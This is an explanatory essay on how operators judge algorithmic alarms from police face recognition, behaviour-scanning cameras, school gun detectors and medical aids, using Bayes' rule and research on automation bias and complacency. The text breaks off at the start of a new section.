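# How operators interpret algorithmic alarms: automation bias and the authority of the machine's label

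## What an algorithmic alarm says and what is left for the operator to judge

An algorithmic alarm is a signal that a computer program raises when its score for some event passes a set threshold. The event may be a person on a railway track, a wanted man's face in a crowd, a gun in a school corridor or a tumour on a scan. The signal usually comes with a label, such as "weapon" or "match". An operator, such as a guard, police officer, nurse or radiologist, receives both and has to decide what is happening and what to do. For about four decades, psychologists and engineers have studied how people respond to such signals. Much of their research deals with automation bias, which means using an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Other studies have found operators who ignore their alarms, and aids that improve people's work.

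Police forces use these alarms in public places. In London, officers set up cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from their use between September 2024 and September 2025. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a page by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. Other programs analyse people's behaviour instead of identifying them. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte*, an explainer for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Berlin's police began testing such software on 6 October 2026 with about 30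 cameras at Kottbusser Tor square.

Schools in the United States run gun detection programs on their security cameras. In October 2025, one of these programs flagged a student's bag of crisps as a weapon at Kenwood High School near Baltimore. In medicine, programs mark possible tumours for radiologists. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which reported on more than 100,000 women in 2025, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read the image.

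### From image to action

According to Schwarzbeck, the Berlin software overlays a stick figure on each person and records poses and movements as vectors, or lists of numbers. It compares these with its training data, the examples its developers used to build it, and uses the whole picture to estimate the context. If it calculates a high enough probability that a scene is relevant to the police, it sends a message and a monitor in the control room switches on. The officer on duty then decides what to do.

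Suppose a man stands near the ticket barrier of a station for six minutes. The camera records his body and his surroundings, but not the text message in which a friend told him to wait there. The software keeps less. It reduces him to a stick figure with no face, skin colour or tattoos, which is why the technique passes for privacy-friendly. The figure also has no eyes, so the man's glances at the departure board are lost unless the program picks them up from the rest of the picture. The software then compares what remains with its training data and produces a score, say 0.71, which does not show which features of the scene raised it.

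The system then compares the man's score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, he sets off an alarm. A score of 0.69 would have set off no alarm, and a score of 0.99 would have set off the same one. Someone has to choose the threshold. Musik (2011), in *The thinking eye is only half the story*, a study of how computer scientists build such systems, notes that developers must fix in advance, for example, the point at which a facial expression counts as anger. London's Metropolitan Police ran their face recognition at a threshold of 0.64 in early January 2026 (*MPS LFR Deployments 2026*, 2026). That figure is a point on the software's own similarity scale, not a 64% chance that two faces belong to the same person, though an operator who saw it might well read it that way.

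The software then converts the score into a label, which may come with a picture. An operator who reads "loitering" can't tell from the word how far the man was above the threshold or what he did to get there. Transport for London (TfL) tested alarms on existing cameras at Willesden Green, a London Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023. *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial, reports that supervisors got pop-up notifications on an iPad and could open one or more still images, in which the software had blurred the faces. Some alarms had three images, taken a second apart. A supervisor could therefore receive a word and a few frames to represent six minutes of waiting. How well the supervisor can judge such an alarm depends a good deal on whether he or she also checks the ordinary camera feed or walks over and asks the man.

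### Labels of fact and labels of interpretation

The word on the screen affects what the supervisor can find out by looking. The same man could be labelled "person", "loitering" or "suspicious behaviour". Musik, borrowing from computer scientists, divides the automatic analysis of video into four levels. The lowest level is the images themselves. The next is simple features, such as a person's presence and track, followed by actions, such as walking or running, and finally interpretations, such as the judgement that the walking or running is suspicious. He calls systems that work on the top level "high-level semantic" surveillance.

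"Person" is among the easiest labels to check, because the supervisor can look at the picture and see whether it shows a man or a coat on a hook. "Suspicious behaviour" is the hardest, because it depends on what the man intends. His posture and position are the same whether he is waiting for his sister or for a chance to slip through the gate. The supervisor may find him shifty or harmless, but nothing in the picture can confirm or refute the label.

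The label "loitering" combines a measurement with a suggestion. A clock can show that the man has stood there for six minutes, but the English word also suggests that he has no good reason to. At Willesden Green the limit in the ticket hall was fifteen minutes, so he would not have set off an alarm, though he would have at a station with a five-minute limit. The limit was ten minutes in what TfL called the safeguarding area, where the designers had suicide attempts in mind and meant the label to bring somebody help. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin*, an article on the Berlin police's plans, uses the category "loitering without reason" in its headline, although a camera can show only how long someone stays, not that he has no reason to.

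The length of a person's stay does not show why they stayed. Musik took part in an Austrian project aimed at recognising bank robbers while they were scouting a branch. The partners, including police and the bank's security experts, agreed on signs such as lingering in the foyer without using a machine, in part because software could measure them. Observers then watched 236 people in bank branches. The average stay in the foyer was 3 minutes and 8 seconds, but 38 people (16%) stayed longer than five minutes, and ten of those stayed longer than ten minutes. All the long stays had ordinary explanations: people queued, struggled with a machine or took their time over a transfer form. Another 17 people did none of the things that customers usually do. Almost half were keeping somebody company, and most of the others glanced in, saw the queue and left.

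A five-minute alarm would have been right about the time for all 38 people, but it would not have shown the bank what they intended. The study could not examine whether robbers stay longer than customers, because the project found no accurate knowledge of how robbers behave on such visits. Musik accepts that the length of a stay can be an indication of suspicious behaviour, but he objects to treating the two as synonyms.

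Working systems mix the two kinds of label. Hackers who attacked Berlin's administration in August 2026 published a police specification for cameras around the city hall and the state parliament. Kurz's *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen* (2026) quotes some of its requirements, several of which can be checked by measurement. For example, the system must detect any abandoned object larger than 30 centimetres that lies there for longer than 30 seconds. The specification also provides for alarms about conspicuous patterns of movement.

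Hamburg's metro company, the Hochbahn, tested five alarms, which Kurz's *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* (2026) lists: a person on the track, a person lying down, too many people on the platform, nobody on the platform, and a physical altercation. An operator can check the first four at a glance, though how many people are too many is open to some argument. Recognising a fight takes more interpretation. Schwarzbeck explains that the software used by police in Mannheim has to distinguish hugging and dancing from hitting and strangling. Yet Hochbahn's press release on the Hamburg trial, *Erhöhte Sicherheit am Bahnsteig* (2026), describes people on the track, people lying down, crowding and fights all as conspicuous patterns of behaviour or dangerous situations.

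In London, TfL wanted an alarm for acts of aggression but lacked the data to train one. It settled for detecting raised arms, a gesture that often accompanies aggression and that a threatened member of staff could also use to call for help. The review still lists the alarm as "Arms raised, acts of aggression" and counts 66 alerts under that name, although the station had no reported incident of workplace violence during the trial. Some of the 66 may come from staff who acted out the gesture to test the system, since the counts include simulations. The software detects only the gesture, which anyone can see on a screen, so the operator still has to judge whether the person is aggressive.

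Factual labels can also be wrong, and a poor picture can make them hard to check. Kayser-Bril's *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* describes how a Google image-labelling service classified a thermometer as a "tool" in a light-skinned hand and as a "gun" in a dark-skinned one, which led Google to change the system. But a closer look at the hand is enough to expose that error. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, makes much the same distinction. It sees no problem with an alarm for people entering a restricted area of a nuclear power plant, but a considerable one with an alarm for "suspicious" activity on a busy subway platform.

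Even when an alarm's label is correct, the operator still has to judge what is happening. At Willesden Green, the label "person on floor" appeared for passengers who had fallen, rough sleepers at the entrances, and people sitting with their legs over the edge of the platform. Each group needed a different response from staff.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alarm is a hit if the event is present and a false alarm if it is not. An event without an alarm is a miss. Raising the alarm threshold generally produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. These terms have meaning only once someone has defined the event. The alarm about the waiting man is a hit if the event is "a person near the barrier for more than five minutes", but a false alarm if it is "a person about to commit an offence".

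TfL built this distinction into its dashboard. Supervisors could answer an alert with "valid, action required", "valid, no action required" or "invalid", and "invalid" applied only when the software had not found what its rules described. Supervisors marked just 1% of alerts invalid, but the rules described a great deal that nobody needed to know. The litter alarm was very accurate, but it found newspapers and paper cups all day and frustrated the staff until the project team switched it off. An alarm on one platform gate correctly went off whenever a driver walked through after emptying a train.

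The 1% figure is also doubtful as a count of errors. Supervisors never acknowledged a large minority of the alerts. The trigger for bicycles and e-scooters could not distinguish e-scooters from children's scooters, and it produced so many false alerts that the team stopped using it. The software also correctly detected pairs of people passing a ticket gate together, many of whom were parents with children. The team marked these alerts "invalid" to correct the system, even though they were valid by the dashboard's own definition.

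Error rates mean little without the number of cases they are based on. In April 2026 Hamburg's government reported a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0% for crowded and empty platforms, but did not state how many alarms the figures were based on. In October a Hochbahn manager told a committee of the city's parliament that some of the zeros were measurements of time rather than percentages (*Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras*).

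Misses are harder to count than false alarms because they produce no alert on the screen. The London police log has columns for true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but none for people on the watchlist who walked past the cameras unrecognised. At Willesden Green, people had to watch hours of recordings to find fare dodgers the system had missed.

Researchers use "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for holding back when it is silent. A supervisor complies by going to the barrier because of a pop-up, and relies on the system by no longer glancing at the monitors because no pop-up has come. The same person may do one without the other, for instance by ignoring every "loitering" alert while trusting the software to detect anyone on the track.

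Operators can rely on the absence of an alarm only if it means that nothing needs their attention, and at Willesden Green it could have several other causes. Most alarms worked only inside zones that the team had drawn on the camera image, and strong sunlight disturbed some of them. Once, a graphics processor failed, and the team noticed after a few days that alerts it had planned were not appearing. Another time, the router's SIM card used up its data allowance, and the system was offline for days. TfL later developed reports to show when cameras were offline. Without such reports, it is hard to tell a failed system from a quiet station.

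### Alerts, diagnoses and recommendations

Alarms also differ in how much of the operator's work they take over. An alert only directs attention, for example by switching on a monitor or putting a coloured frame around the man at the barrier. A diagnosis identifies what is there, such as "weapon", and a recommendation specifies an action, such as "send a patrol". On a mammogram, the equivalents would be a mark beside a spot, the word "malignant", and advice to call the woman back for more tests.

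The organizations that run these systems tend to present them as alerts. The Hochbahn describes automatic notices sent to a control room, which checks each one, and TfL insists that its technology makes no decisions for staff. Most of the labels, however, are diagnoses, and some also imply a recommendation. For example, a supervisor who reads "person on track" does not need to be told to stop the trains.

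Other labels, even when correct, leave the operator to decide whether and how to act. In Ilford, in east London, police facial recognition cameras scanned an estimated 18,285 faces on 6 January 2026 and produced twelve alerts, all of them correct. The Metropolitan Police log lists seven arrests, two other outcomes and three cases of no action. In Harrow on the same day, six of eleven correct alerts ended without action.

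An officer can also act on an alert without deciding what is happening. At Kottbusser Tor, the officer in the control room may dismiss a scene as harmless or send a patrol to check papers and even search people. The square lies in a zone where the city bans knives and other weapons, and police there may check people without a specific cause. Schwarzbeck points out that the officer therefore does not have to recognise an offence before ordering a check. The man who has stood still for six minutes could be searched without anyone having decided what he was doing.

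## How much an alarm should change an operator's mind

Judging whether an operator defers too much or too little to an alarm requires knowing how much deference the alarm deserves. The psychologist Neville Moray criticized early studies of complacency on these grounds, arguing that researchers could not say operators checked too rarely until they had worked out how often an ideal operator would check. For a single alarm, probability theory can be used to work out how much an operator should defer.

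### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 1 in 10, for instance, corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. For an alarm, the rule is:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

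The hit rate is the share of real events that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that do. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the alarm is as evidence. If the ratio is 1, an alarm is equally likely with or without a real event, so it should not change the operator's mind.

A hypothetical gun detector flags 95% of scenes with guns and 1% of scenes without, and one scene in 10,000 contains a gun. The likelihood ratio is 95, so an alarm raises the odds of a gun from 1:9,999 to 95:9,999, which is a probability of about 0.94%. Counting gives the same answer. In a million scenes, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 with guns and 9,999 of the 999,900 without, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

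That share, 0.94%, is the positive predictive value. An operator can easily expect 95% instead, by confusing the chance of an alarm when there is a gun with the chance of a gun when there is an alarm. The alarm is still strong evidence, since it makes a gun 94 times likelier than before, but the initial probability was very small. The absence of an alarm is also informative. Of the nearly 990,000 scenes without an alarm, five contain a gun, or about one in 198,000.

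Engineers knew about this problem long before schools bought gun detectors. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out that collisions are so rare that the probability of one can be quite low even after an alarm from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate.

Published error rates can make it hard to see the positive predictive value, depending on what the publisher divides by. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Metropolitan Police's false-alert rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. An officer looking at an alert needs the share of alerts that are false, which was 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025, according to the South West Londoner. Distrusting every alert would therefore usually have been right in 2020 but almost always wrong in 2025.

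The base rate can also make similar cameras useful in one place and useless in another. Statewatch reports that police cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, scanned almost half a million faces during a pilot and produced one false alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial at London's railway stations had also produced one false match by September 2026, from more than 500,000 faces. The two systems appear to have similar false alert rates, though one error each is too few for a firm comparison.

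But an alert's reliability also depends on the base rate, the share of people passing the camera who are wanted. The first four deployments in the Metropolitan Police log for 2026, all at places the force classed as crime hotspots, produced 32 confirmed correct alerts from roughly 61,000 faces, or one for every 1,900. At that rate, with one false alert per half-million faces, more than 99% of a hotspot camera's alerts would be correct. The station cameras had produced no confirmed correct alerts by June, most likely because the base rate there was lower, though they may also have missed wanted people or run on different settings.

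### When the operator has only a word

An operator needs a hit rate and a false-alarm rate to use Bayes' rule, and the word "weapon" on a screen gives neither. A score may not help much. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the students detained at Kenwood High School allege in a lawsuit that the software assigned a 90% probability to a gun. An operator should take that number at face value only if about nine in ten alerts with that score show guns. Fewer than 1% of all the alerts that reached the county's schools needed police, although some of the others showed replica weapons.

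Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to bare labels of this kind. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the message.) They note that when a message's reliability is unknown, Bayes' rule gives no single correct answer without further assumptions. Each of the 377 participants saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. An on-screen assistant then gave the label "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates.

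On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the assistant's answer. They hardly moved when it confirmed a firm opinion, and they moved furthest when it contradicted one. A fixed likelihood ratio works differently. A ratio of 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but it raises 5% only to 14%, because someone who is nearly sure needs stronger evidence to change their mind. The researchers had told about half the participants how accurate the assistant was and how often it gave each answer for people over and under 21, but this group showed the same pattern. Giving operators the error rates may therefore not be enough to make them follow Bayes' rule.

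### What a second look adds

The Metropolitan Police stress that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. How much a review adds depends on whether the reviewer brings new information.

Suppose an operator looks at each scene the invented detector flags. She recognises 90% of the real guns and mistakes 10% of the harmless objects for guns. Suppose also that her look is independent of the program. This means that, among scenes with a gun, she is no likelier to see one because the program raised an alarm, and the same is true among scenes without a gun. Her "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of its own, 90 ÷ 10 = 9, and it multiplies the odds again:

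(1 ÷ 9,999) × 95 × 9 = 855 ÷ 9,999

That is about a 7.9% probability of a gun. In the million scenes, she confirms 85 or 86 of the 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 of the 9,999 false ones. So even when an independent operator agrees with the program, more than nine in ten of these alarms are false.

Now suppose the operator sees whatever the label suggests. She says "gun" to all 95 correct alarms and to all 9,999 false ones. Her likelihood ratio is 100% ÷ 100% = 1, so the probability of a gun stays at 0.94%. It feels to her like a second confirmation, because she looked and saw a gun. But she rejects none of the false alarms, while the independent operator rejects about 9,000 of them, and each rejection lowers the probability of a gun for that alarm to about 0.1%.

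Most real reviews probably lie somewhere in between, even when nobody is suggestible. A program that looks for guns will tend to flag the harmless objects that most resemble them. At Kenwood, the state's inspector general for education found that hand movements, the position of the object and its reflections had together set off the alert. An operator who misjudges 10% of ordinary objects might misjudge half of the harmless ones the program flags, because the poor picture that misled the software would mislead her too. If she also recognised 95% of the guns, her ratio would be only 1.9, and her "yes" would raise the probability of a gun from 0.94% to 1.8%.

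Adding people helps only as far as they add evidence. If a second operator, as good as the first, independently agreed, the probability would rise to about 43%, and a third would raise it to 87%. If ten people just repeat the label, it stays at 0.94%. If one operator looks independently and nine colleagues copy her, it stays at 7.9%. Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, according to The Baltimore Banner. Even if all fifteen had seen a gun in it, they would have been judging one object in the same footage, so one person who walked over and looked at the student's hand could have learned more than all of them.

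Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, treat this overlap mathematically. They give the example of a doctor who counts the main test results twice, not realising that a program's recommendation already takes account of them. This mistake is called correlation neglect. Extra information can never make decisions worse on average for a person who reasons perfectly, since she can always ignore it, but it can for someone who counts the shared evidence twice.

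In their model, a program helps such a person if the two share little evidence. With moderate overlap, a weak program makes her decisions worse than they would be without it, and only a much better program makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, either the person or the program should decide alone.

These results are about an idealised person, but some evidence suggests that real people make the same mistake. Kovach and colleagues describe a study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and others. In the model that best fit the data, the doctors ignored the overlap between the program's information and their own, so they counted some evidence twice, but they still gave the program's advice too little weight.

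### Where to set the threshold

The table shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms at three thresholds for the invented detector, assuming, as textbooks do, that its scores for scenes with and without guns form two bell curves of equal width. The detector is equally good at telling the two kinds of scene apart in every row.

| Threshold | Guns found, out of 100 | Guns missed | False alarms per million scenes | Correct alarms |
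|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75 | 25 | 500 | 13% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.20% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 20 more guns, with about 475 additional false alarms for each. Lowering it from middle to low finds four more, with about 10,000 additional false alarms for each. Whether the extra detections justify the false alarms depends on how much harm a missed gun and a false alarm each cause, which the software cannot determine.

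Designers of safety-critical alarms usually prefer low thresholds because failing to detect a hazard can be fatal. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, the company whose software flagged the crisps at Kenwood. Matthews reports an allegation, not yet established in court, that Omnilert's system was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired.

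British police forces make a similar choice when they set the threshold for live facial recognition. The College of Policing, their professional body, advises them to maximise the probability of true alerts while keeping the false-alert rate "to an acceptable level", according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. The advice doesn't specify how many false alerts are acceptable, and Liberty Investigates found no legal direction on where to set the threshold.

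*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. This is partly because people stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. A threshold set low to avoid missing events can therefore lead to more missed events when a tired operator has to respond to the alarms.

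### Why an alarm can justify a check but not a belief

At the middle threshold there are about 105 false alarms for each correct one. Checking them all makes sense if the harm a check can prevent is more than 105 times the burden of a needless check. If looking at the picture takes two minutes, finding one gun takes about three and a half hours of somebody's time, which most schools would gladly spend. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), a security trade article, credits one district's detection system with identifying six real firearms. Even if each had come with 105 false alarms, the checks would have taken about 21 hours in all.

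The calculation changes if each false alarm takes up more than two minutes. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that agreed to help train a new detector but switched it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

An operator can check an alarm without believing it. If the chance that an alarm is real is 0.94%, she should think that there is almost certainly no gun, but she should still look, because a needless glance at a screen harms nobody. Sending armed officers requires a far higher probability. Under the written procedure of Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), safety staff first validate or cancel each alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. At Kenwood they cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, passed the alert on and the police came.

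### When it is rational to follow an alarm without checking

Sometimes an operator should act at once. Suppose that a check would settle the matter and that acting unchecked would at least be better than ignoring the alarm. With *p* as the positive predictive value, checking first is then the better choice if:

cost of the check + *p* × harm from the delay < (1 − *p*) × harm of acting on a false alarm

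An operator can reasonably act on an alarm without checking it when the alarm is nearly always right, when checking is expensive or slow, or when acting on a false alarm does little harm. One of these conditions can make up for the lack of another.

A hotel guest who hears a smoke alarm at night should leave, even if he thinks that somebody has burnt some toast. The alarm may well be false, but he would lose ten minutes' sleep by going downstairs and could die if he searched the corridors for a fire. If the alarm goes off in his own kitchen, with the toast smoking in front of him, he loses nothing by checking and should look before he wakes the family.

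Both mistakes with a gun alert can do grave harm. A delay could give a gunman time to shoot, and the Kenwood students say that officers with drawn guns made them kneel and handcuffed them over a bag of crisps. At a positive predictive value of 0.94%, sending armed police before anyone checks the alert would be right only if delaying the response to a real gunman did more than 105 times as much harm as an armed response to an innocent person. That is possible if the check takes twenty minutes, but much harder to argue if it takes one or two. Staff can also lock the doors while somebody looks at the picture, since locking them unnecessarily does far less harm. If six alerts in ten were correct, the case for calling the police immediately would be much stronger.

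The man who has waited six minutes near the ticket barrier is a different case, because the answer depends on the label. If the alarm means only that he has been there for more than five minutes, the supervisor can accept it without checking, since the timing is reliable and an error of a few seconds would hardly matter.

If the label is "suspicious behaviour", nobody knows the hit rate, but 16% of people in Musik's bank foyers lingered innocently, which gives a rough idea of the false-alarm rate. Even if every offender lingered that long, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 6. If one person in 10,000 at the station were planning an offence, the alarm would raise the probability that this man is planning one from 0.01% to 0.06% at most. If offenders linger no longer than anyone else, the alarm would not raise it at all. The supervisor might still ask whether he needs help, which takes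 a minute and may be welcome, but searching him would require much better evidence.

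## What automation bias is and how it was measured

Few operators work through Bayes' rule when an alarm sounds. In the early 1990s psychologists began to measure how people respond to automated aids, mostly with airline pilots in mind, because computers were taking over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection in the cockpit. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that devices meant to reduce human error might also cause new kinds of error. In 1996 they defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as "if the computer flags it, something is wrong".

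In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the project, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated warning or instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A station supervisor who has stopped glancing at the monitors makes an omission error by failing to notice a passenger who collapses outside the zone the software covers. The supervisor makes a commission error by sending a patrol to search the man at the barrier because the screen displays "suspicious behaviour", even though the camera feed shows him hugging his sister. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that too much compliance leads to commission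 errors and too much reliance to omission errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, defines automation bias as a tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". People can only discount evidence they have noticed, so this wording, unlike the 1996 definition, seems to leave out the supervisor who never looked at the monitors. The difference is small in practice, because the safety report's aviation examples include people who overlooked problems that a system had failed to flag.

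The word "overly" is more of a problem because it requires a standard for how much reliance is right. The 1996 definition omits the word but still needs such a standard, because taken literally it also covers a hotel guest who rightly leaves when he hears a smoke alarm. To show that a shortcut is a bias, researchers need some evidence that people would have done better without it.

### Trust, complacency and justified reliance

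Automation bias concerns what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, follows a common definition of trust in automation as the attitude that a system will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. A supervisor may trust the software and still look at the camera feed before acting, or may distrust it and follow it anyway because four other things need doing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risks among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system.

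In one of the experiments that Romeo and Conti review, radiologists rated advice on chest X-rays as poorer when they believed it came from an AI, but they still relied on it. Alberdi and colleagues also found automation bias among breast-screening staff who said they mistrusted their software. A trust questionnaire therefore can't show whether someone has the bias, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that several recent reviews criticise researchers for measuring reliance that way.

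A complacent operator checks an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, which may cause no harm for years if the system never fails. An operator who checks carefully, sees that the evidence contradicts the alarm and still follows the alarm shows automation bias without complacency. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classed both problems as "misuse", meaning overreliance that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Romeo and Conti use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably. Distinguishing them makes the experiments easier to interpret, because researchers study complacency by measuring how well people monitor a system, and automation bias by observing what they decide when the system is wrong.

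Justified reliance on an alarm can produce the same mistakes as automation bias. A supervisor who sensibly stops the trains at every "person on track" alert will sometimes stop them for a plastic bag. So a single error, even one with terrible consequences, does not show that the operator was biased.

### An aid that was wrong twelve times in a hundred

Skitka's team wanted to know whether an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise notice. Someone who overlooks a gauge with an aid might have overlooked it without one, so the team needed a comparison group. They gave 80 undergraduates the same simulated flights and gave half of them an automated monitoring aid.

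The flights ran on W/PANES, a NASA program that simulates the steering and monitoring work of airline pilots. Each student sat alone at a screen divided into four parts. In the first, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, the task that took the most attention. The second showed a map, and the student had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a coloured triangle. The third showed gauges, with buttons to press if an indicator entered a red zone. The fourth displayed messages from the aid about these events, with instructions for responding.

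Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid gave no message for six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers told the aided students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the other instruments were always right. When asked afterwards, they all remembered that the instruments were accurate.

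Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also obeyed 3.92 of the six false instructions on average. Only one of them obeyed none, and nearly half obeyed five or six. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The table shows how both results can be true.

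| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no message (6 events) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a false instruction (6 events) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The unaided students never saw the false instructions. The figure of about 6 follows from their other scores.)

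The aided students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. At those rates, an aid that was wrong on about a fifth of events would have given no net benefit. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but in a real cockpit, missing one failing engine would outweigh responding faster to eleven routine messages.

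The NASA report also gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but its own average of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%, and only 59% fits the group's overall score. The abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), emphasises that the unaided students did better. This was true for the 12 events where the aid was wrong, but not for all 100 events taken together.

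The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when about 94% were. They therefore believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and they knew that the gauges on the same screen were never wrong, yet they still obeyed about two-thirds of the false instructions.

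Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of the false ones, with a correlation of −0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. (The report's text describes this relationship the wrong way round, but its table of correlations is clear.) There was a stronger correlation, 0.66, between obeying false instructions and feeling that the aid had allowed them to offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. Only 39 students provided these data. They answered the questions after flying, so their behaviour may have shaped their answers as well as the reverse.

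The participants were students earning course credit, and missing a gauge put nobody's life at risk. But the low stakes probably don't explain the omission errors, because the unaided students had equally little at stake and noticed 97% of the same events. No such comparison is possible for commission errors, because the unaided students had no aid whose false instructions they could follow.

### Other tasks and the cost of looking

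Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already tested complacency in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while supervising an automated engine-monitoring system that sometimes failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants noticed 33% of the failures under constant reliability and 82% under variable reliability. Variable reliability seems to have given people a reason to keep checking, whereas those whose automation never changed could get used to leaving it alone.

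The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Evidently the failures were visible, and participants with several tasks missed them because their attention was on the joystick or the fuel. A guard who only watches one monitor is in a better position than a station supervisor who gets alerts on an iPad while answering passengers' questions. But a single task can also be demanding enough to cause the problem. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review, write that automation bias is more closely associated with mental load than with the number of tasks.

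Moray objected that nobody in complacency research had worked out how often an ideal operator would check, and his objection applies to results like these. An operator with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, so even one who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. That operator should also look least often at whatever seldom fails. A missed failure therefore does not prove that the operator checked too little. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

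The flight task illustrates how much effort thorough checking can take. A gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student had to look at least once every ten seconds to catch every gauge event. That comes to about 400 glances over the eight flights. The aid failed to announce only four gauge events (the other two unannounced events were on the map), so roughly one glance in a hundred would have revealed an event the aid had missed.

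The unaided students did look that often, or nearly so, yet their steering was not significantly worse and they reported no more effort than the aided students. The results therefore give no sign that the aided students were saving their attention for something more valuable, which would have made looking rarely reasonable. Moray could still have replied that the researchers never told the students how many metres of steering error were worth one missed gauge, and without that rate nobody can calculate the best way to divide attention.

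In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation. In their model, the best pattern of checking was the same whether the automation was reliable or not. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which partly supports the idea of complacency. But those people's monitoring improved as the experiment went on, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

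Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to Moray in a 2010 review. They accepted that complacency has to mean checking less than some standard requires, and pointed to newer experiments that had such a standard. In these, an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated technical system, and the operator needed a known set of readings to verify each diagnosis. The researchers could therefore count how many of those readings the operator opened. Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on how people allocate attention.

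The reply answers half of the objection. An operator who opens two of the five readings needed to verify a diagnosis has not verified it, but whether opening the other three would have been worth the time depends on how often the aid is wrong and what else the operator should be doing. The newer experiments can show that people act without knowing whether the aid is right, but not, on their own, that those people chose badly.

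### Causes other than too much trust

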